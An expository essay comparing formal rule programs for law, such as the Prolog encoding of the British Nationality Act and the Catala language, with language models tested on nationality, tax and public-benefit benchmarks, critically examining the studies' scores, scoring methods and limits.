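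Leith also objects that the "if" of formal logic differs from the "if" of ordinary language. In textbook logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so "if the moon is made of cheese, Peter is a citizen" counts as true. The difference has little effect on the program, which draws a conclusion only after it has established every condition.

The historical argument is stronger. Legal expert systems received heavy funding in the 1980s, but Leith found hardly any in use outside the laboratory. He quotes Kowalski's admission in 2001 that logic programming had not lived up to its most ambitious promises. But Kowalski was explaining why programmers preferred languages like Java, which has little to do with whether statutes can be written as rules. Public agencies have also run rule programs for decades, mostly for taxes and benefits. Chalkidis and colleagues report that Danish public-sector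 case-management systems use rule graphs like the one for student grants.

Bench-Capon (1994), in *Legal Theory and Legal KBS*, answers another critic, Robert Moles, who held that law is not rules at all. Bench-Capon takes an extreme case in which a judge may award a benefit to anyone who seems deserving, and writes it as a rule with two conditions, that the judge is deciding the claim and that the claimant seems deserving to that judge. More realistic legislation adds conditions such as being over 65 and living in the UK. The judge must still agree that each condition is met, and a determined judge might treat a 55-year-old in very poor health as 65. The program identifies what someone has to decide, then draws the conclusion from those decisions.

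This is a good reply, but it narrows what a rule program can guarantee. Bench-Capon, who had worked for the department responsible for social security, gives the example of a pension for married women who were too ill to do "a substantial amount of their normal household duties". The drafters chose "substantial" to leave room for judgement, and different officials then treated claimants very differently. A program would have applied the rule the same way every time, but each official would still have decided what counted as "substantial". Bench-Capon concedes that Moles's criticism may be fair when applied to the original nationality program, which Bench-Capon thought represented "a rather extreme view".

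### Interpretation hidden in the rules

Even where the Act contains no vague words, whoever writes the rules has to interpret it. The Act did not specify when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen. The wording of section 1(2) suggests the date of birth, but Sadri's rules use the day someone finds the baby, because the date of birth may be unknown. Someone who sees only the program's answer will not know that a programmer made this choice.

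COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, describes two more problems in its assessment, *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* (2022). The program treats the Act in isolation, so later court decisions do not affect its answers. It also leaves the user to interpret vague terms, and the user's reading may differ from a court's.

Sergot and colleagues accepted much of this. They compared the rules to the axioms of a mathematical theory, which can be used to prove theorems but have no comparable proof that they are the right axioms. They therefore kept each rule close to the wording of the Act so that people could compare the two. A lawyer who disagrees with the date for abandoned babies can find that line and change it, but the date a language model uses is not written down anywhere.

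### Exceptions in Catala

How easily a lawyer can check a rule depends a great deal on how the programming language handles exceptions. Statutes usually give the general case first and the exceptions later, sometimes after many pages, whereas programmers usually test for the special cases first. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language that follows the order of the statute. The code for each paragraph sits next to the legal text, and an exception can modify an earlier rule without anyone rewriting that rule.

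Catala is based on default logic, in which a rule holds unless something defeats it. Delaët, Merigoux and Fromherz (2021), in *Turning Catala into a Proof Platform for the Law*, write a rule with exceptions as ⟨e₁, …, eₙ | condition :- result⟩. A program evaluates it as follows:

- It checks all the exceptions e₁ to eₙ.
- If exactly one applies, that exception supplies the result.
- If two or more apply, the program stops with a conflict error.
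- If none applies, the program checks the general condition. If the condition is true, the general result holds. Otherwise there is no result.

Section 11 fits this pattern, with the general route to citizenship as the base case and subsection (2) as an exception. The programmer can rank exceptions so that one takes precedence over another. If two unranked exceptions apply to the same person, the program reports an error, which may mean that the law is ambiguous or that the programmer missed something. If no rule covers a case, the program reports a missing result, whereas the Prolog program would return an ordinary "no". Delaët and colleagues proposed using software to prove, before a program goes into use, that neither problem can occur for any possible person.

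Merigoux and colleagues restrict Catala to laws that are "algorithms in disguise", such as taxes, pensions and family benefits, where the terms are well defined and officials need little judgement. They do not claim to have solved open texture. Within those limits, the method uncovered a bug in the French government's benefits program. Like Catala, Logical English, developed by Kowalski and colleagues, is meant to make rules easier for lawyers to read. It expresses Prolog rules as restricted English sentences.

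### Nationality rules given to language models

Language models can read a statute directly, so one might give them the text without formalising it first. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested this on 225 made-up cases in *Confidently Wrong*. All three work for Aethis, whose product is a rules engine, a program that executes written rules and gives the same output for the same input. It uses a solver to decide whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together.

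| Rules | Source | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of life in the UK | Real law and guidance | 56 |
| Knowledge of English | Real guidance | 43 |
| Certification of spacecraft crew | Invented statute | 68 |
| Insurance of construction projects | Invented wording, modelled on real clauses | 58 |

The models received the full text of the rules, along with the facts of each case as a list of labelled values, such as the applicant's age. Having the facts already organised this way favours the engine. The models had to decide whether the applicant qualified or, in the insurance cases, whether the policy covered the claim. Each model normally answered three times, and the majority answer counted.

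The first two sets come from naturalisation, the process by which an adult immigrant becomes a citizen. An applicant meets the requirement on life in the UK by passing a test, being under 18 or at least 65, or getting a medical or discretionary exemption. Every model tested on this requirement got all 56 cases right.

The English requirement shows how the state can reduce open texture. The 1983 program left terms such as "sufficient knowledge of English" to its user. Official guidance has since broken this term down into routes such as nationality of a mainly English-speaking country, an approved language test or a suitable degree. Despite traps such as expired tests and a special rule for bilingual Canada, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 got 43 out of 43. The small GPT-5-mini got 42, and the even smaller GPT-5-nano got 21.

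The leading models therefore made no mistakes on the parts of the study that use real nationality law. Their error rate could still be several per cent, because the 95% confidence interval for a perfect score on 43 cases begins at 91.8%. Simpson and colleagues also note that they left out other naturalisation requirements that have more complicated exceptions.

### Required unless B, unless C

The invented spacecraft statute has exceptions to its exceptions. Crew members need flight readiness, which means at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt in any case. Let

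- A = at least 500 hours and a licence
- B = aged 60 or over
- C = the mission is orbital
- D = at least 1,000 hours

"A is required unless B applies, unless C applies" means that a person passes if A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) is true, where ∨ is "or", ∧ is "and" and ¬ is "not". With the exemption for experienced pilots, the formula becomes

A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D.

One applicant is 59, has exactly 1,000 hours and no licence, and meets all the other requirements. A is false because the applicant has no licence. B is false, so B ∧ ¬C is false whatever the mission. D is true, which is enough to make the formula true, so the applicant qualifies. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 correctly accepted the applicant each time.

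Simpson and colleagues suggest that the models treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. They call the general problem "exception chain collapse". That description fits some errors better than others. Opus also rejected a 60-year-old on an orbital mission who had 999 hours and a licence. This person loses the age exemption and narrowly misses the one for experience, but needs neither, because A is true.

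In March 2026, GPT-5.4 got all 68 spacecraft cases right, Sonnet 4.6 got 62, Opus 4.6 got 61 and GPT-5-mini got 51. The researchers then ran Opus ten more times on each of the seven cases it had failed, and it was wrong in all 70 attempts, so taking the majority of several answers would not have helped. The 70 attempts don't measure how common such errors are, because the researchers had picked the cases that Opus failed, and they had written 20 of the 68 cases after seeing where models went wrong.

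All seven errors were wrongful rejections. The researchers wrote a new prompt that warned about chains of exceptions and told the model to consider each exemption separately. Opus then wrongly rejected four applicants but wrongly accepted 20, including some with 499 flight hours and some with expired medical certificates. Its accuracy fell from 89.7% to 64.7%. GPT-5.4 made one error with the new prompt.

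This result is evidence against only one prompt. A more obvious remedy is to have the model decide A, B, C and D separately and then combine the answers. Simpson and colleagues planned to test this, along with worked examples and self-criticism, but had not done so by July 2026.

### Different scores under the same model name

In April 2026, the researchers repeated the spacecraft test. Opus 4.6, under the same name, now got 67 out of 68. GPT-5.4 got 56 of the 58 insurance cases right in March, and in April it got all 58 right, along with 16 new ones. One of its March failures involved a rule for projects worth £500 million or more, which it applied correctly to a project worth £800 million but not to one worth exactly £500 million.

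Simpson and colleagues conclude that the companies changed the models without announcing it. Chance can hardly explain the improvement in Opus, which had just failed the same cases 70 times in a row. But the test software may also have contributed. The paper says the prompt and software were unchanged, yet it names different scripts for the original tests and the repeat. The researchers had already corrected a GPT-5.3 result because their software had cut off some answers and counted them as wrong. They also withdrew a finding that GPT-5.4 did much worse when told to reason less, because none of their published scripts produced the original figure and a careful repeat gave a perfect score. They deserve credit for reporting both problems, but such problems make it harder to attribute every change to the models.

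Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 to 60, which could easily be chance. Nobody can repeat the tests of GPT-5.3 because OpenAI withdrew it between March and April.

Even if every change to a model were an improvement, an immigration office might test and approve one version in March and be running a different one in April. Written rules stay the same until somebody edits them, and the office can rerun its tests after each edit. But if a language model reads the application and fills in the values for the rules engine, a change to that model can still alter the decision.

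### What the engine's perfect score means

The engine agreed with the answer key on all 225 cases, which was almost inevitable because its own rules served as the standard. Simpson and colleagues attribute the perfect score to deterministic execution and do not claim that the rules are correct. If someone had typed 600 hours where the statute has 500, the engine would have applied 600 consistently. The comparison therefore tests whether language models agree with the engine's rules.

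How far this evidence can be trusted depends on who wrote the cases. Lisa Doake, an immigration solicitor with more than twenty years of experience, wrote the nationality cases and validated the legal formalisation. Paul Simpson, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance cases, and no insurance specialist checked them.

By April, the leading models had caught up with the engine on the original insurance cases, so the researchers wrote 20 harder ones. GPT-5.4 with its reasoning set to "low" got all 20 right, the same as the engine. At its default setting, where it answered without reasoning, it got 19, as did Sonnet 4.6. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 got 18.

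All three imperfect results disagreed with the answer key on the same case, in which a builder damages sound property to get at a defective part on a £200 million project. The policy restores cover for such damage on projects worth £100 million or more, and all three models answered that the claim was covered under this rule. According to the key, the claim fails an earlier condition and the rule about large projects therefore doesn't apply. The commentary supplied with the policy describes this gap in cover, so the key may well be right. Since three of the four setups gave the same answer, though, an insurance lawyer should check the wording before anyone counts those answers as errors. Simpson and colleagues treat the disagreements as model failures, which assumes that the key is right.

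Checking the rules can be difficult. Legalese's *Default Reasoning and Exceptions*, part of the documentation for a legal programming language, argues that a reviewer who sees only a simplified formula has to check the logic of the simplification as well as the legal content. A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D is short, but it no longer shows which part is the general rule and which parts are exceptions. That can matter in court, where each side may have to prove different parts. Chalkidis and colleagues similarly complain that legal experts struggle to understand solver code as a whole.

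### The test on LegalBench

Simpson and colleagues also used LegalBench, a public collection of legal tasks with answer keys that they had not written. The facts came as ordinary text, so Sonnet 4.6 extracted them and the engine applied the rules. The researchers chose three tasks because the rules combine several conditions. One of the three concerns hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. A program picked six more tasks at random. The table gives the number of correct answers.

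| System | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Engine, with Sonnet 4.6 extracting facts | 96 | 804 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75 | 796 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 88 | 791 |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89 | 506 |

Over all nine tasks, the system with the engine got 900 of 949 right, significantly more than any of the models alone. On the random tasks, its lead over the two Claude models was about one percentage point and not statistically significant. Most of those tasks require a single judgement, such as whether a contract contains a certain kind of clause. The rules therefore have little to combine, and the engine mostly returns Sonnet's answer.

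GPT-5.4's low score on the random tasks comes largely from the format of the prompt. On one task, the worked examples in the standard prompt led the model to answer "yes" almost every time, and it got 83 of 154 right. Without the examples it got 143 right, and the engine's system got 150.

The chosen tasks provide the best evidence for written rules, because Sonnet did much better when it only had to extract the facts. But the comparison is uneven, because the researchers had refined the engine's instructions using all the test cases, including those they later counted, while the models alone got LegalBench's standard prompts. The engine also helped a stronger model less. On all 94 hearsay cases, it raised Sonnet's accuracy from 76.6% to 90.4%, but Opus 4.7's only from 83.0% to 86.2%. Part of the gain may come from splitting the problem into separate questions, which a prompt could do without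 an engine.

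## US tax and benefit law: language models against written rules

Tax law is a good place to compare models with written rules because the answer is an amount, which a model is unlikely to get right by luck. Companies have also sold written tax rules for decades, in software whose rules engine turns a taxpayer's entries into a finished return. Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *TaxCalcBench* that companies have only ever built about a dozen such engines for US taxes. Federal and state income tax rules run to more than 75,000 pages, and a single entry, such as whether the taxpayer is married, can affect thousands of calculations. According to *Law And Order* (2026), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) needed $16 million and more than two years to build its own filing system, Direct File.

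When a language model calculates someone's tax with the statute in the prompt, it only has to apply the rules. If it is given only the facts, it must also recall the rules from its training. If it can look up documents, it doesn't have to recall every rule, but it does have to work out what to search for.

### The statute in the prompt

SARA (StAtutory Reasoning Assessment) is the best-known test in which the model is given the statute. Nils Holzenberger and colleagues published it in 2020. They edited nine sections of the federal tax code to make them unambiguous and independent of other sections, then wrote 376 cases about invented people. The model must decide whether a section applies in 276 of the cases and calculate how much tax someone owes in the other 100. They also translated every section and case by hand into Prolog, the language of the British nationality program. The Prolog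 version solves every case because it defines the correct answers.

In 2023, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested GPT-3 on SARA in *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* GPT-3 beat the best earlier results but did poorly on simple invented statutes that it could not have seen in training. Even with the text in the prompt, it apparently could not apply an unfamiliar rule reliably.

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2026), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, tested newer models on the 100 cases that ask for an amount. An answer counted as right only if it matched to the nearest dollar. They compared three methods:

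- Direct: the model reads all nine sections and the facts, then calculates the tax itself.
- Own program: the model reads the same text but writes a Prolog program containing the relevant rules and facts. A Prolog engine runs it. If the program fails or takes more than ten seconds, the system gives no answer.
- Hand-written statutes: the engine already has the human translation of the statutes. The model sees the five most similar cases with their translations and only has to translate the facts of the new case.

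The table gives the number of right answers, wrong answers and cases without an answer.

| Model | Direct | Own program | Hand-written statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

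When the models wrote their own programs, all five gave fewer wrong answers, largely because many programs did not run. Only o3 also got more cases right. A program that runs can still misstate the law, and DeepSeek-V3's programs gave 43 wrong answers.

The hand-written statutes helped DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, the two models without special training in reasoning, much more. Both could turn a story about a taxpayer into formal facts fairly well but could not reliably calculate the tax. Part of their gain may come from the five worked examples, which Jurayj and colleagues did not test separately from the statutes. GPT-5 gained only ten cases, and written rules also helped stronger models less in the hearsay test.

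DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did far worse with the hand-written statutes than without them. Jurayj and colleagues suggest this is because it was trained to work through the steps itself, while this task mostly required copying the format of the examples.

### What a wrong answer costs

A taxpayer cares about the size of an error as well as the number of errors. Jurayj and colleagues therefore estimated what it would cost a company to offer each system and pay for its mistakes. They assigned every case a cost:

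- If the answer is too high, the cost is the whole overpayment.
- If it is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of the tax owed, the cost is 20% of the shortfall, which is the statutory penalty for a substantial understatement.
- If the system gives no answer, the cost is $270, the average amount an American spends on filing.
- Otherwise the cost is zero.

If someone owes $20,000, an answer of $21,000 costs $1,000, and an answer of $13,000, which is $7,000 too low, costs $1,400. But an answer of $16,000 costs nothing, because the shortfall is below $5,000. Charging nothing is too generous, since a real taxpayer would at least owe interest, and it lets a system look cheap by moderately understating the tax.

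The average over the 100 cases is the system's break-even price. A system that always declined to answer, sending everyone to a professional, would have a break-even price of $270. GPT-5 calculating directly was right 76 times, but its price was $299, so on average the company would have done no better by using it. o3's price was $6,432, even though it got more cases right than GPT-4.1, whose price was $533. o3 made 44 errors, which cost over $14,000 each on average.

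With written rules, the price fell sharply, to $47 when o3 wrote its own programs and to $16 when GPT-5 used statutes already translated by hand. These prices leave out the cost of translating the statutes. A company could spread that cost over many customers, but it would have to update the translation whenever the law changed.

Jurayj and colleagues also ran systems twice and accepted an answer only if both attempts agreed. For GPT-4.1 with the hand-written statutes, this cut wrong answers from eight to five and the price from $248 to $40. When one attempt was direct and the other used the hand-written statutes, GPT-4.1 gave 47 right answers and no wrong ones, and left 53 cases to a professional. The price rose to $143 because each refusal costs $270. GPT-5 was already accurate enough with the hand-written statutes that a second run nearly doubled its price. A few large errors can change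 these averages a lot, so the small differences between systems mean little. The 90% interval for GPT-5's $299 is plus or minus $288.

### Calculating a return from memory

TaxCalcBench, published in July 2025, tested whether models could prepare a tax return without looking anything up. It has 51 fairly simple, made-up federal returns for the 2024 tax year. The models received every fact they needed and short instructions for each line of the main form, but no tax tables and no instructions for the additional forms. Bock and colleagues tested four models, all now well over a year old. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every evaluated line right on 32.35% of returns, and the others did so on 23–27%.

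In one case, Claude Opus 4 had to find the tax on $26,000 for a "head of household", a filing status mainly for unmarried people who support a child or relative. It applied the rates correctly: 10% of the first $16,550 and 12% of the remaining $9,450, which comes to $2,789. The right answer was $2,792. For incomes below $100,000, the IRS requires taxpayers to use a printed table, which has one entry for all incomes from $26,000 up to $26,050, based on the midpoint of $26,025. Claude either hadn't learned the instruction to use the table or didn't follow it. When Bock and colleagues accepted answers within $5 of the correct amount, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose to 51.96%.

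A $3 error would do little harm, but other mistakes were more serious. Gemini 2.5 Flash computed a 2024 health insurance credit using a federal poverty level of $15,060 instead of $14,580. The first figure is the poverty level for 2024, but the 2024 credit uses the level for 2023. Models coding hospital notes made a similar mistake when they supplied real codes for the wrong disease.

Bock and colleagues work for Column Tax, which makes a tax engine, and they took their test cases from the ones the company uses to check that engine. As in the nationality tests, the engine is also the standard for correct answers, so it scores 100% by construction. They concluded that tax filing still needs such engines. That conclusion is in the company's interest, but the 2025 results supported it.

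### Accuracy per field and per return

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 81.22% of the lines right but fewer than a third of the returns. If a model gets each field right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n fields right with probability pⁿ. The table shows how quickly pⁿ falls as n grows.

| Accuracy per field | 5 fields | 20 fields | 50 fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
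| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

A model that fills in 99% of fields correctly would still get almost one in five 20-field returns wrong. To get 99% of these returns right, it would need about 99.95% accuracy per field.

Errors on a tax return tend to occur together. If a model gets someone's income wrong, it will usually get the taxable income, the tax and the refund wrong too. Errors are therefore concentrated on some returns, which leaves more of the others fully correct. If errors on 20 lines were independent, a line accuracy of 81.22% would make fewer than 2% of returns fully correct, far below Gemini's 32.35%. Line accuracy alone is therefore not enough to work out how many taxpayers would have a correct return. The share of correct returns also has a limit, because it counts a return with one mistake the same as one that is mostly wrong.

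### Taxes and benefits for 100 households

Newer models do much better from memory. In PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* (2026), 46 models are given the facts about 100 American households and must provide 18 amounts or eligibility decisions under 2026 rules, without using tools. PolicyEngine makes an open-source rules engine that covers federal taxes, income taxes in all 50 states and the main benefit programmes. *policyengine* (Ahmadi et al., 2026) presents the software as a tool for analysing tax and benefit policy.

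On 30 September 2026, GPT-6 Sol was first with 95.0% exact matches, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 93.7%. The small model GPT-6 Luna reached 92.1% for a fifth of a cent per household. Max Ghenis (2026) tested models in February for *PolicyBench v2*, and the best came within 10% of the right answer 72.3% of the time. That version had different households and outputs, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the newer models did better on a stricter measure.

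The 95% figure may overstate how well a model applies the rules. Some of the outputs are yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone qualifies for WIC, a food programme for mothers and young children. Many households presumably receive nothing from several of the programmes, so a model can often be right by answering zero. If errors were independent, a model with 95% accuracy on 18 outputs would also get all 18 right for only about 40% of households. The real share is probably higher, for the same reason as with tax returns.

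GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol but scored more than four points lower, at 90.6%. Some scores depend on how the test asks for an answer. Claude Opus 5 scored 84.0% under PolicyEngine's standard method, which prevented it from thinking before it answered, and 90.0% when it could think.

In February, Ghenis also gave three models access to PolicyEngine's software, and all three scored 100%. This shows very little about whether models can use a rules engine, because the same software had produced the answer key and the final scoring took the amounts directly from its output. The test program had trouble finding the amounts in the models' wordy replies. With this scoring, a model could have misreported a result without losing a point. A perfect match with the key also does not mean that the amounts are legally correct. PolicyEngine describes its reference outputs as "not administrative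 truth", meaning that they are not decisions by the agencies that run the programmes.

### Filing a return with documents to hand

A person preparing a return can read the instructions and ask the taxpayer about anything unclear. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, from Columbia University, tests whether models can do the same. Its answer key comes from 3,142 written rules covering 63 issues in federal income tax for individuals. Each rule determines one field on a form and specifies the facts and other fields it depends on, when it applies, what it does to the field and its official source. For example, one rule for the medical expense deduction cites section 213(a) of the tax code. A certified public accountant checked every rule against its source.

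Running the rules on a taxpayer's facts produces a completed return and a record of how each amount was calculated. DAPLab used this to choose its 55 test cases, all for the 2025 tax year. An accountant designed ten as starting points, a language model invented facts that would trigger more rules, and an accountant reviewed all 55 cases and returns. Together the cases cover all 63 issues. Two typical cases share only about a fifth of the issues or rules that either involves, so a model can't do well by handling only one kind of taxpayer correctly.

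The model receives some of the facts, a fixed collection of IRS guidance and an empty workbook. It has to get the remaining facts from a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the exact question asked, so it learns about medical bills, for example, only if it asks about them. It has 30 minutes per case.

DAPLab tested nine models and measured three things. The table gives the best score on each.

| Measure | Best model | Score (%) |
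|---|---|---|
| Final outcome on the main form is correct | Claude Fable 5.1 | 81.8 |
| Fields that an accountant marked as important are correct | Claude Fable 5.1 | 91.9 |
| Every important field in the return is correct | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.0 |

No model got more than 64.0% of returns entirely right, so even the best one made at least one important mistake on more than a third of them. Fable 5.1's final outcomes look better, but the same limit means that at least 17.8% of its returns combined a correct outcome with a wrong field. This can easily happen in US taxes. For example, miscalculating a medical deduction doesn't change the tax of someone who is better off taking the standard deduction. The mistake could still matter if the taxpayer's circumstances change or someone reuses the figure elsewhere.

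Stronger models concentrated their errors in a few issues. Opus 5.5's error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. DAPLab can see this because each important field is linked to the rules that produce it. A company could use the same information to send returns with medical deductions to an accountant and let the model handle the other returns.

Access to the IRS documents raised GPT-6 Astra's share of entirely correct returns by 7.3 percentage points, or about four of the 55 returns. Models improved far more on the medical calculators when they were given the exact rule. Astra's training may already have covered most of the tax rules it needed. The model may also have failed to find the passages that would have corrected its remaining mistakes. DAPLab reports the comparison for only one model, so it is hard to tell which explanation matters more.

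*RuleTrek* (2026) gives an example of the second problem in a tax case that depends on a netting rule, which requires the taxpayer to offset some amounts against others before going further. The model Qwen3.8-Flash found this rule when it used a graph of the rules and their connections. When it had to search the original documents, it missed the rule and calculated the wrong tax, $16,564. It had spent several steps inspecting worksheets and checking its output, but checking a calculation doesn't reveal a rule that was left out of it. A rules engine avoids this omission if its programmers included the rule and connected it to the right fields.

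### Food assistance and local rules

Benefit law adds another difficulty, because the same programme can work differently in different states. States administer the federal Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), and ten of them leave much of the work to counties or other local bodies.

One example is the limit on an applicant's savings. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports a test that asked models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank was eligible. Older models tended to answer that the person probably was not. The best newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, correctly answered that 37 states and the District of Columbia had no limit and listed the 13 states that did. The older models seem to have learned the general federal rule but not the exceptions that now apply in most of the country.

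*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, covers a much wider range, with 459 questions about tasks such as applying for SNAP, reporting a change in income and replacing a lost card. Few of the answers are numbers, so the benchmark scores replies against lists of required points that SNAP experts checked. In June 2026 Vals AI compared 13 models in four settings: with and without web search, each with and without a chance to ask the user questions. The first column gives average scores in per cent from the archived original version of the benchmark, and the second gives those from version 1.1.

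| Setting | Original version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, no search | 42.9 | 28.2 |
| One reply, web search | 49.5 | 32.7 |
| Conversation, no search | 50.0 | 52.7 |
| Conversation and web search | 56.3 | 58.4 |

Vals AI emphasises that conversation added 24.5 points in version 1.1. It added only about seven in the original version, so the gain depends heavily on how the test works. It makes sense that conversation helps, since a caseworker would also start by asking where someone lives and who is in the household. Search added between 4.5 and 7 points in both versions, with or without conversation, which is close to what the IRS documents added for GPT-6 Astra.

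By 12 October, Claude Opus 5 had reached 76.93% with conversation and search. GPT-6 Sol, the leader on PolicyBench, scored 56.63% on the same test and ranked 40th. A model can evidently calculate a household's benefits well and still be a poor guide to obtaining them. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to a single cause, but Vals AI's experts found that models had particular trouble with the procedures of states, counties and local offices. Much of this information is in internal manuals that agencies don't publish, so models can't have learned it from the web or find it with web search.

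A rules engine would not help much here either. PolicyEngine can calculate how much SNAP a family should get, but it doesn't contain a county's procedure for rescheduling a missed interview. The agency would first have to make the procedure available to programmers or to a model that can look it up.

Models also did worse on some recent changes in the law than on others. Congress changed the work requirements and immigrants' eligibility at the same time, but exceptions to the work requirements were among the easier topics and questions about immigrants were among the harder ones. Vals AI suspects the models had seen far more discussion of the work requirements. Similarly, models recalled medical codes best when the codes appeared often on the web. An agency that updates a rule program has to enter both changes, however much attention each received.

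### Finding the right authority

In corporate tax, the first task is often finding which rule applies. Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) has 193 test questions by tax professionals on matters such as reorganisations, penalties and disclosure. Models can search the web, look up a statute or regulation by its citation, read documents and use a calculator. A language model marks the answers against a list of required points, and an answer that fails any of the most important ones scores zero.

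Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest overall score in September, 77.64%, but it satisfied every requirement on only 49.22% of the questions, and no other model did better on that measure. As with tax returns, partial credit makes the results look much more complete than they are.

The models' scores differed widely on 30 questions that ask for the governing rule and its best source. GLM 5.3 scored 81.29% and GPT-5.5 scored 44.23%. The best score for calculations was higher, at 87.97%, even though looking up a rule might seem simple. More searching did not guarantee a higher score. GPT-5.6 Sol used its tools 113 times per question, including 43 web searches, but ranked seventh. The three leading models used their tools 41–49 times per question and relied more on looking up the text of the law directly.

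The strict scoring accounts for some of the failures. One published question is whether a partner in a business can get a refund of certain tax credits in New York and California. Twelve of 18 models scored zero, and eleven of these didn't meet a requirement to explain how New York treats a partner with credits from more than one business. The question doesn't mention such a partner. An expert adviser might well cover the point, but a model that left it out could still have answered correctly.

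Vals AI also checks whether the sources in an answer exist. Lawyers have had good reason to worry about this since the invented court cases of 2023. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl et al., 2024) found that the models of the time gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of specific questions about real federal court cases. In Vals AI's 2026 test, about 800 of the models' 164,123 tool uses were requests for a statute or regulation under a citation that matched nothing. Many of these citations were incomplete rather than invented. For example, the model had left out the subsection.

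These requests show the benefit of looking up a citation before using it, because the model gets an error message instead of passing a nonexistent source to a lawyer. They don't measure how often finished answers contain invented citations. A high score doesn't guarantee real sources, since an answer can keep 70% of its score when every citation is fake. Even a real source may not support the model's claim, so someone has to read it and compare the two.

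## Checking knowledge that exists only in a model's weights

A lawyer can check a model's citation against the statute, but class relations and rules that exist only in a model's weights have no outside copy, so checking them means examining the model itself. Researchers have tested samples of a model's answers, examined its internal activity, written down its knowledge by questioning it, and changed one fact in it to see whether related facts changed too. For different reasons, none of these methods yet shows that a model's knowledge of a field is complete, consistent and current.

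### What error-free tests establish

Suppose a model answers a fraction p of some collection of questions wrongly, and someone tests it on n questions drawn at random. The chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n answers are right, the highest error rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. For example, 300 correct answers in a row show the error rate is probably below 1%, and 3,000 show it is probably below 0.1%. One error among the n answers raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

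An ontology with 350,000 classes, slightly fewer than SNOMED CT has, contains about 122.5 billion ordered pairs of different classes (A, B). For each pair, a model must correctly classify whether every A is a B. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without an error. Even then, the model could be wrong about some 122,500 is-a relations, roughly one for every three classes.

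Random pairs are also a poor test, because almost all of them are unrelated. If each class had 20 broader classes above it, 7 million pairs would be true, or 57 in a million. A program that always answered "no" would then be right 99.994% of the time. A sample of 3 million pairs would contain only about 170 true ones, so an examiner would have to test true relations separately. If a model got all 3,000 true relations in such a test right, it could still be missing 7,000 of the 7 million.

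The bound holds only for the kind of question in the sample. GPT-4 scored much higher on Mount Sinai's billing codes when common codes were more likely to come up than when every code counted equally. Neither score measures how often the model would be right about a particular rare disease. Elhelo and colleagues also found that a test in one question format gives limited assurance about performance in another. The bound also applies only to one fixed model. Claude Opus 4.6 answered the spacecraft cases differently a month later under the same name, so an examiner would have had to repeat the test.

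### Reading class structure from a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these activations, such as the parent of the class in the text. If that works, they might be able to read the implicit ontology directly instead of asking the model one question at a time.

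In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for a hierarchy in the vectors a model uses to choose its next word. They took 593 noun classes and 364 verb classes from WordNet, a hand-built hierarchy of English words, and estimated a vector for each class from some of its members. In the small model Gemma-2B, the other members of a noun class mostly scored close to 1 along its vector, and random words close to 0. Park and colleagues also proved that, if such vectors exist, the vector for "animal" must be perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal". Pushing the model towards animals then leaves the relative chances of "bird" and "mammal" unchanged. The measured vectors fit this prediction.

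*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique, found the same pattern for categories made of random, unrelated objects, and for animal categories in a model with random, untrained vectors. In a space with 2,048 dimensions, as in Gemma-2B, two random directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. A reply defending the original paper, in the discussion of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, reports that when different words were used to estimate each class's vector, the pattern disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones. This answers part of the objection, but the dispute shows that a hierarchy can easily appear in the geometry without the model having learned it.

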